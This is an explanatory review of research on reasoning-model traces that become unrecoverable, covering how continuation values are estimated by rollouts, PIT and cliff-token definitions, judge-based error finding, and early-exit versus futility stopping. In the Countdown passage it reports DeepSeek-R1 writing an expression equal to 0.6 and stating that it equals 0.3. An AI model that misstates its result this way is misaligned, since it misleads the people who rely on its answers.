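# Reasoning models that commit to unrecoverable solution paths: evidence and implications for stopping generation early

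## What does it mean for a line of reasoning to become unrecoverable?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. The text it writes in one attempt at a problem is its trace. Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. A trace often runs to thousands of tokens. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured an average of 8,281 reasoning tokens per trace across six open-weight models working on mathematics, science and programming.

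A line of reasoning is unrecoverable once the model has lost nearly all chance of reaching a right answer. Some traces that end in a wrong answer reach this point well before the end, and the model keeps writing anyway. The extra text uses computation and time, and a long, fluent derivation of a wrong answer can mislead readers. Software that recognised the state could end the attempt there and use the computation for something else. How much this would help depends on how often traces fail in this way, which nobody can count without a precise definition of "unrecoverable".

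### How a model writes a trace

A model produces its trace one token at a time. At each position, it uses the problem and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Eventually the model closes the trace with a special marker and then writes its response to the user, as *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes.

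Because the model's tokens are drawn at random, two attempts at the same problem rarely match. Suppose a model gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.7 and the digit 7 a probability of 0.2 at some point. Of a hundred attempts that reach this point, about twenty will continue with a 7. Each later token depends on all the earlier ones, so one different digit can lead to a different calculation and a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values give less probable tokens more weight.

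In ordinary generation, a model cannot erase what it has written. It can write "wait, that is wrong" and restart a calculation, but the wrong line stays in the text it uses to compute the next token.

Three terms describe a trace that is still in progress. A prefix is the problem together with the part of the trace written up to a given point. A rollout is a fresh continuation, sampled from a prefix and run to a final answer. The continuation value of a prefix is the probability that such a continuation ends in a correct answer. For a prefix *s*:

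V(*s*) = P(the final answer is correct | *s*)

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition; other papers call the same quantity the success probability or the value function. Researchers estimate it by running rollouts and counting the correct ones. Before the model has written anything, the prefix is the problem alone, and its continuation value is the model's ordinary success rate on that problem.

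The value of a prefix is also an average over the tokens that could come next, each weighted by its probability:

V(*s*) = Σ p(*v* | *s*) · V(*s* followed by *v*)

It follows that a token can lower the value sharply only if the model had a real chance of drawing a better one.

### One wrong digit

*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies single tokens at which the continuation value drops steeply. It gives a short example from MATH500, a set of mathematics problems that researchers often use to test models. The problem asks for the sum of the positive divisors of 500, and then for the sum of the distinct primes that divide that total. The divisors of 500 add up to 1,092. Since 1,092 = 2 · 2 · 3 · 7 · 13, the answer is 2 + 3 + 7 + 13 = 25.

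Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 1,092 and correctly began to factorise it as 2 · 2. It then wrote a 7 where the factorisation needs a 3, and finished the line as 2 · 2 · 7 · 7 · 13. It added the distinct primes 2, 7 and 13, and answered 22.

The trace was still recoverable just before that 7. Once the 7 was in the text, most continuations, though not all, ended in a wrong answer. One multiplication would have exposed the error, since 2 · 2 · 7 · 7 · 13 is 2,548, more than twice the number the model set out to factorise. The model had room to do this check but usually did not.

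Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is not a reasoning model in the sense used here. It writes a fairly short worked solution, with few chances to recheck its steps. The same sequence can take up far more text in a long trace. Subhnil and colleagues describe a trace in which the model sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error, and then builds on that error. The continuation value is high before the error and near zero after it, even if the later algebra is careful.

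### Unrecoverable for a given model, under given limits

Any text can be continued with a correction. Someone could take any prefix of the 1,092 trace, add a sentence pointing out the mistake, and carry on to 25. The continuation value measures whether this model will do so. In a proof in *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show that for a perfect model, the value of a prefix equals the reward of the best possible completion. A perfect model that had written the wrong 7 would therefore still have a continuation value of 1. A low value describes the model as much as the text, and a stronger model given the same prefix might well finish it correctly.

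A prefix's value also depends on the sampling settings. At temperature zero a prefix has only one continuation, so its value is either 0 or 1. At a higher temperature the same prefix may have a value of 0.2, because in one sample out of five the model rechecks its work.

The token limit also affects which prefixes count as unrecoverable. Subhnil and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens for a full trace but capped each rollout at 4,096. A continuation that would have found its error after 5,000 tokens counts as a failure under that cap, so a higher cap might change a prefix's classification from unrecoverable to recoverable. The researchers state that their classification of failures depends on these limits, the number of rollouts and the threshold.

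The threshold for calling a prefix unrecoverable is a choice that varies between studies. Subhnil and colleagues treat a prefix as unrecoverable when its estimated value is at most 0.1 there and at every later point they tested. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) counts a failed trace as "locally recoverable" if even one alternative continuation, sampled from just before the failure began, reaches the right answer. A prefix from which one rollout in 64 succeeds is far below the 0.1 threshold, but that one success is enough to make it locally recoverable under the second definition. Percentages from the two studies therefore can't be compared without an adjustment.

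All these definitions consider only whether the final answer is correct. A continuation that reaches the correct answer through an invalid argument counts as a success, so a prefix can count as recoverable even if the model reasons poorly from it.

### Two reasons to stop

There are two different reasons to end a trace before the model does, and papers often use the same name for both. Early exit applies when the answer already seems settled and further reasoning would be wasted, so the software closes the trace and prompts the model for its answer. Futility stopping applies when the trace is unlikely to reach a correct answer at all. Asking for an answer would then be pointless, so the software should discard the attempt, start again or return nothing.

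*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the first kind. In the methods it covers, the model writes as usual until a checkpoint, where a verifier scores the trace so far. The score may reflect how confident the model is in a provisional answer, how spread out its next-token probabilities are, whether successive provisional answers agree, or whether recent steps repeat earlier ones. To get a provisional answer, the software copies the trace, ends the reasoning in the copy and lets the model respond. If the score passes a threshold, the method inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its final answer from the trace so far.

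Futility stopping addresses a different concern, that models keep producing plausible derivations on problems beyond their ability. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this futile reasoning in a paper whose main title is also *Knowing When to Quit*. They test for it with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In one case, the model DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. After several failed attempts, it wrote down an expression that equals 0.6 and stated that the result was 0.3. Without special instructions, the five models in the main comparison almost never gave up, even at difficulty levels where one of them got more than 65% of the puzzles wrong. On the 0.3 puzzle, an early exit would only have produced a wrong expression sooner.

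A signal that works for one purpose can fail badly at the other. In the 1,092 trace, once the false factorisation is in the text, repeated requests for a provisional answer could well return 22 every time. An early-exit rule would treat this agreement as a sign that the model had finished, and return the wrong answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) applied two popular early-exit signals to full traces from five models on five benchmarks and checked the answer at the first point where each signal fired. The answer was wrong 44% of the time when the signal was high confidence, and 64% of the time when it was three identical provisional answers in a row.

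Agreement between provisional answers shows only that the current answer persists. It is not evidence that the trace is unrecoverable, even when the answer is known to be wrong. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports a trace whose provisional answers had settled on a wrong value but which reached the correct answer, 46, when left to run.

The two kinds of stopping depend on different probabilities. One is the chance that the answer is right if the model stops now, and the other is the chance that it will be right if the model continues. At the start of a hard problem, the first may be close to zero while the second is high, because the model has not done the work yet. A rule that used the first in place of the second would abandon nearly every hard problem at the start.

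Guan, Li and colleagues measured the first probability in their study of reasoning length. They cut each trace at many points and had the model answer from the reasoning before the cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the point where this accuracy first peaked. This is a strong argument for early exit, at least in principle, but finding the peak took many trial answers and the answer key. The result is weak evidence about lost traces, because the models answered about 72% of the problems correctly when they reasoned to the end, so much of the reasoning after the peak belongs to attempts that succeeded.

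Papers use overlapping terms for early exit and futility stopping. Nguyen and colleagues use "early stopping" for early exit. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of AI agents, uses the same phrase for ending a run when the model predicts that success is infeasible, which is futility stopping. Davidov and colleagues, whose rule gives up when the chance of success is too low, also describe it as a way to "exit early". The typical mistake in early exit is taking an answer that more reasoning would have corrected, while in futility stopping it is ending a run that would have succeeded, which *BAGEN* calls a false abort.

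### The claim and its status

In the same paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, Davidov and colleagues make the claim examined here, that in practice "reasoning models often embark on solution paths that become unrecoverable partway through ...".

The sentence is a remark accompanying a theorem about a rule that stops generation whenever the continuation value falls below the value of giving no answer. The theorem shows that this rule never lowers the expected reward, and raises it if the continuation value can ever fall that low. The remark is meant to assure readers that this happens, but has no citation or measured frequency to support it.

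The theorem also does not require such a strong claim. If giving no answer is worth 0.4, a prefix from which three in ten continuations succeed is low enough to trigger a stop, though nobody would call it unrecoverable. The theorem could therefore be correct even if the remark is wrong. The paper's experiments do not settle the matter either. They use Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, which write step-by-step solutions but not the long traces of reasoning models, and on mathematics they mainly measure how accurate the remaining answers are after the rule removes the unpromising ones.

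The remark also applies to only some failed traces, since a trace that becomes unrecoverable partway must have been recoverable at first. Subhnil and colleagues call this kind of failure a PIT. The remark excludes what they call capability gaps, which are problems the model could not have solved from the start, and near misses, which are failed traces from which a correct answer stayed within reach at every point tested. All three kinds of failure end in a wrong answer, so the answer alone does not tell them apart.

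Testing the claim therefore requires continuation values from many points along many failed traces, written by models that reason at length. Several groups have published such measurements since 2025, nearly all on mathematics and on open-weight models far smaller than the strongest systems of late 2026. A more capable model may catch a mistake like the misplaced 7 more often, so the frequencies these groups report may not apply to those systems.

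## How can researchers tell that a correct answer is out of reach?

Most estimates of how often traces become unrecoverable rest on counts of correct rollouts, usually with only a few rollouts per prefix.

### From a trace to a row of success rates

Subhnil and colleagues used the method on hard mathematics problems with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open-weight reasoning model. They took each trace that ended in a wrong answer and cut it at its blank lines, merging neighbouring pieces until every step had at least 400 tokens. The model then wrote 8 rollouts from each prefix ending at step 0 (the problem alone), step 1, step 2 and every second step after that. A program compared each final answer with the reference answer, and the prefix's success rate was the share of correct answers. The researchers then remeasured some prefixes with 16 rollouts.

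One rollout in each set ran at temperature zero and the others at 0.7, so the success rate mixes two settings. If only the temperature-zero rollout succeeds in a set of 8, the rate is 0.125, which is above the 0.1 threshold, so the prefix counts as recoverable.

Grading errors can also make a solvable problem look out of reach. In this study, the grading program rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "true" where the reference answer was "yes". A model that always answered in that form would seem to fail every time. Correcting these errors changed the share of each failure type by at most 0.6 percentage points.

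A success rate does not show which wrong answers the model gave. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracks how often the model reaches each candidate answer when it continues from successive prefixes of its reasoning. The paper calls a failure "never discovered" if the correct answer was never the most common one, and an "escape" if it was the most common at the start but not at the end. In a "stochastic miss", the correct answer was still the most common at the end, but the model happened to draw another. These categories differ from those based on a success-rate threshold. For example, a correct answer that comes up in 30% of rollouts, behind a wrong one at 50%, counts as "never discovered" even though it is well within reach.

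### Earlier definitions of the point of failure

Researchers first used such rollouts to make training data. In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) had a model write 4 completions from each step of a wrong solution. They called the first step from which no completion succeeded the "first pit", and trained models of about 7 billion parameters to avoid it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the average position of the first pit moved from step 1.86 with 4 completions to step 3.13 with 32, because the larger samples caught successes that the smaller ones missed.

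In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) marked the first step whose estimated value was the lowest in the solution. In most of their experiments, this value was the chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed, which is generally higher than the continuation value. For example, a prefix from which 10% of single continuations succeed scores 41% on this measure.

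In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested single tokens rather than steps. They ran 64 rollouts after every token of 200 wrong solutions by a base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They defined a "critical token" as the first token after which no rollout succeeds, with the added condition that every later token has a success rate below 5%. They found one in 199 of the 200 solutions. This is less striking than it sounds, because the solutions include the final answer, and few continuations will end in a different answer once a wrong one is in the text. The success rate should therefore reach zero there at the latest.

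### The best reachable value

Subhnil and colleagues build the condition about later text into a single quantity. The best reachable value at step *t* is the highest continuation value at that step or any later step of the same trace:

V\*(*t*) = max V(*t′*) over all *t′* ≥ *t*

This value never rises along a trace. The PIT step is the first step where the value is 0.1 or less. If that is step 0, the failure is a capability gap. If it is a later step, the failure is a PIT. If the value stays above 0.1 to the end, the failure is a near miss.

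An invented trace shows why the definition needs the maximum:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts out of 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first-pit rule and the rule of Setlur and colleagues both pick step 2, since it is the first of several zeros. But the answer was still reachable at step 2, because the model went on to prefixes from which three and then two of eight rollouts succeeded. The best reachable value puts the loss at step 8, which makes this trace a PIT. If the trace had ended at step 6, it would have been a near miss.

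The choice of rule often changes which step researchers identify. When Subhnil and colleagues applied the lowest-value rule to their PITs, the result matched the step given by their own definition in only 15% of cases for the smaller model and 12.5% for the larger.

The maximum depends on text the model has not yet written. Suppose the true continuation value at step 2 of the invented trace was 0.05, and the model then happened to draw one of the rare continuations that recover. The best reachable value at step 2 would still be high. But the most that software could have used to decide whether to stop at step 2 was the 1 in 20 chance of recovery, and stopping might have been sensible. The PIT step therefore describes a finished trace, while a decision to stop depends on the continuation value at that moment.

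### What a count of zero establishes

If the true continuation value is *p*, the chance that *K* independent rollouts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the values that remain plausible after *K* failures:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*K*)

| Rollouts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the true value | Chance of this result if the true value is 10% |
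|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 66% |
| 8 | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 17% | 19% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 0.1% |

Eight straight failures are thus compatible with a prefix from which almost one in three continuations succeeds. The upper bound on the success rate falls to 10% only after 29 straight failures.

A PIT has more evidence behind it than one such count, because the success rates must also stay low at every later prefix. If the true success rate were 10% at each of five consecutive prefixes, the chance that all 40 rollouts would fail is only 1.5%. A long run of zeros is good evidence that the correct answer went out of reach at some point, but weaker evidence that this happened at the first zero. A PIT near the end of a trace has less support because few prefixes follow it.

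Chance can also make a lost trace look recoverable. One success in 8 rollouts gives a rate of 0.125, which is above the threshold. At a prefix with a true value of 3%, this happens 22% of the time. Over ten such prefixes, the chance of at least one lucky success is 91%, and a single one pushes the PIT step later or turns the trace into a near miss. With 16 rollouts a prefix needs two successes to pass the threshold, and the chance at each prefix falls to 8%. (These calculations treat all rollouts as draws at one temperature.)

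Subhnil and colleagues measured some traces of the smaller model twice, which indicates how much such errors matter. They used 4 rollouts per prefix in one measurement, rising to 8 at some prefixes, and 8 and 16 in the other. Of the 815 traces classified as PITs with fewer rollouts, about one in ten had a different label with more rollouts, with 76 classified as capability gaps and 8 as near misses.

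They also report that the shares of the three failure types change by less than two percentage points when the threshold moves between 0.05 and 0.10. Part of this stability comes from the small samples. With 8 rollouts, the possible rates are 0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on, so every threshold in that range gives the same labels. A threshold of 0.15 is above 0.125, and it reclassifies some PITs as capability gaps.

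### When is a drop at one token real?

Steps of 400 tokens cannot show which word or digit did the damage. Ko and colleagues looked for it by running 64 rollouts after every token and comparing the success rates on either side of each one. Since both rates are noisy, they count a token as a cliff only if the drop exceeds a threshold that grows with the noise:

drop > 0.1 + 1.645 · SE, where SE = √( *a*(1 − *a*)/64 + *b*(1 − *b*)/64 )

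Here *a* is the success rate before the token and *b* is the rate after it. SE is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between the two rates. The factor 1.645 comes from a one-sided z-test at the 95% level, a standard test of whether one proportion is lower than another. The extra 0.1 excludes small drops, even if they may be real.

Whether a drop of a given size counts depends on where it starts. A drop from 0.20 to 0 has a standard error of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.18, so it counts. A drop from 0.60 to 0.40 is equally large but does not count, because rates near one half vary more by chance, which raises the threshold to about 0.24.

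Some false positives still get through, because the test runs at every token. If a trace stayed at a true value of 0.5 for 1,000 tokens, chance alone would produce about three cliffs. In a follow-up, the researchers drew fresh rollouts just before and just after the first cliff in each failed trace. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, the success rate fell from 60% to 23%, so most of those drops were real. For Qwen3-4B on the same problems, it fell only from 38% to 36%, although every cliff had originally shown a drop of at least 18 points. The Qwen3-4B comparison covers only four traces, but its result is what we would expect if some of the cliffs were noise.

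A cliff is a sudden drop in value, whereas an unrecoverable prefix is one whose value is low, however it got there. A trace can drop from 0.9 to 0.6 at a cliff and still be recoverable, or decline from 0.5 to 0 in small steps without any cliff. Critical tokens, which mark where the success rate has already reached zero, often come too late to show what went wrong. Ko and colleagues had models resample failed traces from just before the first cliff and from just before the critical token. Resampling from before the cliff succeeded more often in 18 of 19 comparisons. On the grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 43% of the time from before the cliff and 12% from before the critical token.

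### The price of precision

Measuring every token takes a lot of compute because each of the *T* tokens in a trace needs *N* rollouts that run to the end. The rollouts total roughly *N* · *T*²/2 tokens, so a trace twice as long requires four times as many. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 A100 GPU-hours to measure 1,610 traces, one for each pair of a model and a problem. A grade-school problem took about half a GPU-hour, and a problem from AIME 2025, a difficult math contest, took about seven and a half.

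To save computation, they stopped measuring a trace once its success rate had been zero for 20 tokens in a row. That amounts to 1,280 consecutive failures, so they had good reason to think the correct answer was out of reach. But because they stopped there, their data cannot show any later recovery.

None of their seven models wrote the long traces of a reasoning model. By the same formula, one 8,000-token trace would need about 2 billion tokens of rollouts. For a trace of that length, the first pass of the step-level method needs 96 rollouts, or fewer than 400,000 tokens under the 4,096-token cap. Subhnil and colleagues could label more than 50,000 failed traces because their method needs so many fewer tokens.

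Measuring at wider intervals loses detail. Ko and colleagues found 41% of the cliffs when they compared success rates every 4 tokens, and 35% when they compared them every 32 tokens. A rate can fall and recover between two measurements, or several small drops can add up to what looks like a cliff. Wider intervals are less of a problem for finding PITs, because a lasting loss still shows up at the next prefix measured.

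A binary search can reduce the computation further because the best reachable value never rises as a trace continues. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on their stored success rates, repeatedly halving the interval that contained the PIT step. The search used an average of 6.6 measured prefixes per trace and came within two steps of the original PIT step 80% of the time. Because it used the same noisy rates that had defined those steps, this result demonstrates a saving in computation but doesn't establish whether the labels are accurate.

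### Asking a judge to find the mistake

An approach that takes fewer resources is to have another language model read the trace and point to the error. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 traces from four models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. They divided each trace into paragraphs and gave it to the model GLM-4.7 together with the correct answer. GLM-4.7 marked the earliest paragraph containing a wrong commitment, meaning an erroneous assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that substantially restricts the later reasoning. Two people checked 100 of its judgments and agreed with 93% of them, but they might have agreed less often if they had been asked to find the paragraph themselves.

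The judge locates an error in the text, not the point at which the model can no longer recover. A model might adopt a false assumption at step 3 and keep a fair chance of revising it until step 15. The judge would mark step 3, but rollouts would put the PIT step at 15. A judge that knows the correct answer may also mark an error that did little harm.

A correct answer can go out of reach before the visible error. Lin and colleagues compared their critical tokens with the tokens that human annotators had marked as errors. The two differed in 65% of wrong solutions to grade-school problems and 87% of wrong solutions to MATH problems. In the MATH set, the critical token came before the marked error in 56 solutions and after it in 31. In one example, every rollout failed once the model had written "owed", though the word was not itself a mistake, while "paid" in the same place made a correct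 answer much more likely.

Chen and colleagues therefore also sampled 36 continuations, or rollouts, for each trace. These started from points after the wrong commitment, preferably where the model questioned its own work. The share that succeeded is the trace's "escape probability". Because this average covers several points, it measures how hard the error is to escape overall but cannot show when escape became unlikely.

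### Puzzles whose state a program can check

In some puzzles, a program can determine whether a solution still exists without sampling from the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ARBOR* for logic-grid puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. If the numbers are 6, 6, 6 and 6, multiplying two of them leaves 36, 6 and 6, and 36 − 6 − 6 is 24. Dividing one 6 by another leaves 1, 6 and 6, which cannot make 24.

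A language model first translates each step of a reasoning trace into a formal operation, such as deriving a result or rejecting a hypothesis. An ordinary program then tracks the state of the puzzle and checks whether a correct solution is still reachable from the current branch.

This check shows whether a branch of the puzzle contains a solution, whereas a continuation value measures how likely the model is to reach a correct answer from a given prefix. A prefix that ends in a dead branch can still be recoverable, because the model can abandon that branch and try another. A branch may also contain a solution that the model will almost never find.

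The translation also introduces errors. It was at least 89% accurate on each type of puzzle, but a single mistake among the many steps of a long trace can corrupt every state the program tracks afterward. When four annotators reviewed steps at which the model had supposedly abandoned a line that could still succeed, they confirmed only 32%. The annotators may have been wrong in some cases, since readers can rarely tell from a trace whether an abandoned line was still viable. The method also needs puzzles with a finite set of possibilities and checkable answers, which rules out mathematical proofs and most open-ended work.

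### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

A program that tracks the puzzle's state can detect a step that does not follow, but when rollouts are graded only on the final answer, a lucky guess counts as a success.

The risk is greatest when there are few possible answers, as Hwang and colleagues note for true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. A model whose reasoning has completely failed on a yes-or-no question can still guess and will be right about half the time, so its continuation value stays near 0.5, far above any threshold for an unrecoverable prefix. The value falls below 0.1 only if the model gives the wrong answer almost every time.

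Problems whose reference answer is yes, no or a single letter account for 47% of the smaller model's failed traces in Subhnil and colleagues' data. For those traces, an "unrecoverable" label shows that the model kept arriving at the wrong option, while a "recoverable" label may reflect only guessing.

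## How many failures become unrecoverable partway, and where in the trace?

On hard mathematics problems, about two in five failed traces from two small reasoning models became unrecoverable partway, and more than half were unrecoverable from the start. Subhnil and colleagues estimated these shares by sampling rollouts along the failed traces in a collection of 288,000 attempts. Other researchers asked a language model to find the first serious error in each failed trace. They reported that a much larger share became unrecoverable partway, and at a much earlier point in the trace.

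### The rollout census

Subhnil and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B the same 35,854 problems. Nine in ten came from DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems, and were rated 7 or higher in difficulty. The rest came from the two hardest levels of MATH. Each model made four attempts at nearly every problem. Qwen3-4B failed in 20% of its attempts and Qwen3-8B in 17%.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
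|---|---|---|
| Failed traces | 28,699 | 24,871 |
| Capability gaps | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| PITs | 39.2% | 38.2% |
| Near misses | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| Median position of the PIT step | 70% of the trace | 75% of the trace |

(The PIT and near-miss percentages follow from the counts in the paper's appendix.)

The table counts traces, not problems, which gives capability gaps extra weight. A problem the model never solves adds four failures, while one it solves three times out of four adds only one. If each problem counted once, capability gaps would probably make up a smaller share.

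Capability gaps made up a similar share of the smaller model's failures across the DeepMath topics, between 48% and 60%. The share was higher on MATH problems, at 77% in geometry.

*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between failures due to unlucky sampling, which more attempts can fix, and structural failures, which persist however many attempts the model makes. This supports treating capability gaps as a distinct group, but it does not help to count PITs, because a new attempt can succeed after either a PIT or a near miss.

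### How good were the chances that the models lost?

A "recoverable" failure may have had anything from a slim chance of success to a near-certain one. Subhnil and colleagues grouped 9,364 of the smaller model's PITs by the highest success rate measured anywhere along the trace. That rate peaked at 25% or less in 34% of them and above 75% in 18%. The larger model's PITs were similar, at 32% and 20%. Among near misses, the success rate peaked above 75% in about 59% of traces for both models.

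The best reachable value was also usually low just before the PIT step, although for some PITs it was still above 25%. Typically, then, a modest chance of success had already shrunk before it crossed the threshold, rather than falling from a high value because of a single sign error.

Some of these modest chances may be sampling error, and more rollouts would probably turn some PITs in the table into capability gaps.

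The 4,096-token cap on each rollout can cause the opposite error, making a PIT look like a capability gap. If a problem needs a long solution, rollouts from early prefixes might hit the cap before they reach an answer. Rollouts from later prefixes needed less new text, but in a failed trace those prefixes might already contain the mistake.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) indicates how large this effect can be. In its experiment, two newer small models restarted MATH problems from scratch under four token limits. The share that Ministral-3 3B solved rose from 0% at 1,024 tokens to 19% at 2,048, 45% at 4,096 and 79% at 8,192, while Gemma-4 E4B's share stayed between 10% and 12%. A 4,096-token cap would thus make many problems look too hard for Ministral-3 when it only needed more tokens, but would hardly change the result for Gemma-4. Finding out which of the two Qwen3 resembles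 would require repeating the census under a higher cap.

Grading adds further uncertainty because some answers marked wrong may have been correct. The grading program could not parse the final answer in 2,853 of the smaller model's PITs and capability gaps, about a tenth of that model's failures, and counted them all as wrong.

The two-in-five figure is thus an estimate with errors in both directions, but only a large correction would make PITs rare in this collection.

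### Wrong commitments in 89% of failures

Chen and colleagues looked for the first wrong commitment in each trace, using the model GLM-4.7 as a judge. In a sample of 484 failures, they report that 89% contained a "thinking trap", their term for an early wrong commitment that the model does not go back and revise. The share was lower for larger models:

| Model | Failures | Share with a thinking trap |
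|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 169 | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 121 | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 108 | 87.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86 | 80.2% |

The problems came from a hard subset of DAPO-MATH-17K, a collection used for training models. The researchers chose 1,500 problems that at least one of the four models got wrong, including 350 that none of them solved. Because the sample was selected for difficulty, it cannot show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

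The judge had the correct answer, so it could identify a failed trace before looking for the reason it failed. Its instructions were to identify "exactly one trap", but they allowed an empty reply if it found none. Two people reviewed 100 of its judgments, checking both the marked paragraph and the judge's list of the model's later attempts to question or repair the error. They agreed with 93% of the judgments.

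Much of the 89% follows from the definition, because a trace that ends in a wrong answer usually contains an error that was never corrected. Some failures can still fall outside the definition. An arithmetic slip does not count as a wrong commitment, and a model can run out of tokens, or correct one bad assumption and then fail for another reason. The figure therefore shows that the judge attributed most failures to a lasting false assumption or an unjustified leap rather than a slip. It does not show that the model had a real chance of success before that point, or that it had none afterward.

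The same judge also found wrong commitments in many successful traces. The paper's appendix covers 200 problems that exactly three of the four models solved, so at most 200 traces failed. The judge marked a wrong commitment in 313 of the 591 traces left after filtering, so at least 113 traces with a wrong commitment succeeded. The failed traces differed in that the model had not corrected the commitment, which is close to restating that they failed.

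In another 406 traces, the judge labeled a wrong commitment as never escaped, but the final answer was correct. Chen and colleagues removed these traces from their training data as inconsistent. Either the judge missed the correction, or the commitment did less damage than the label implied. The label "did not escape" therefore reflects how the judge read the text and doesn't measure the model's remaining chance of reaching a correct answer.

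Data in the appendix also suggest that 89% is on the high side. In the larger set from which the researchers built their training data, 270 failures had no wrong commitment, and the judge marked the wrong commitment as corrected in another 343. At most 2,890 other failures had an uncorrected wrong commitment, so the share was 83% or less.

### Early errors and late losses

According to Chen and colleagues, 44.4% of the wrong commitments lay in the first fifth of the trace. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* reports even earlier errors for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on problems from the AMC and AIME contests. Over 85% of its errors began in the first 30% of the trace, based on step labels from Gemini 3 Pro with human checks. In the rollout census, by contrast, half of the PIT steps came after the 70% mark for the smaller model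 and after the 75% mark for the larger.

These results do not necessarily conflict, because the judges identify when the error occurs, while the rollouts show when the model no longer has a real chance of repairing it.

Chen and colleagues' own rollouts support this explanation. Continuations sampled after the wrong commitment still reached the correct answer about 16% to 20% of the time when the commitment was in the first fifth of a trace, and 10% to 11% of the time when it was in the last fifth. By Subhnil and colleagues' 10% threshold, the average trace was still recoverable after an early mistake. These averages can combine errors that the model would often correct with others that it almost never would.

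Bulut's experiment also indicates that a model's chance of success can stay intermediate. In 148 cases, one to three of the first four attempts had succeeded, so Bulut sampled four more. In 55 of those cases, three to five of the eight attempts succeeded. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate, but the result is hard to reconcile with a single moment at which success turns from likely to impossible.

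The two methods also tend to widen the gap between the early and late estimates. A judge that marks the earliest error will usually pick a step near the start of a trace, even if a later error did more damage. The PIT step comes after the last prefix that still looked recoverable, so one lucky rollout near the end can move it later. Neither method finds the point where the chance of success fell most.

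The two sets of failures differ too. The median PIT step excludes capability gaps, which by definition were out of reach at step 0. Capability gaps make up more than half of the census, so including them would move the median to step 0. The judges' samples can include such failures. If a problem is too hard for the model, an early wrong assumption may be a symptom of the difficulty, and removing it might not lead to a correct answer.

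In the second judge-based study, researchers returned to the step just before the error in each failed trace and sampled new continuations. In just over 20% of the traces, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. In the rest, none did, even though the error was no longer in the text. More sampling might have rescued some of these traces, but others probably involved problems too hard for the model, which solved only 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and 13% of the AIME 2025 problems in the same study.

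Because the continuations started before the error, the 20% measures how often the model could have avoided the error, not how often it could have recovered from it. The result also shows that an identifiable error is not always what made the correct answer unreachable.

### What the value curves look like

A more direct way to reconcile early errors with late losses is to plot the continuation value along a failed trace. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) did this for failed Qwen3-4B traces on AIME 2026 problems, sampling 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced prefixes per trace. In the traces the paper shows, success rates are high at the earlier prefixes, then fall sharply and stay low.

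This is the pattern the term PIT describes, on problems from 2026. But the curves illustrate individual traces, and the paper does not report how many failures follow this pattern. In the census, success rates were low just before most PIT steps, so a steep fall from a high value may be the clearest kind of PIT but not the most common.

The token limit may also have made the fall steeper. In Jeon and colleagues' set-up, a prefix and its continuation share a limit of 8,192 tokens. If a trace has already used 7,000, the continuation has fewer than 1,200 left to find the mistake and solve the problem again. A low success rate at that point may mean that the model had too few tokens left to recover, whether or not it could have done so with more.

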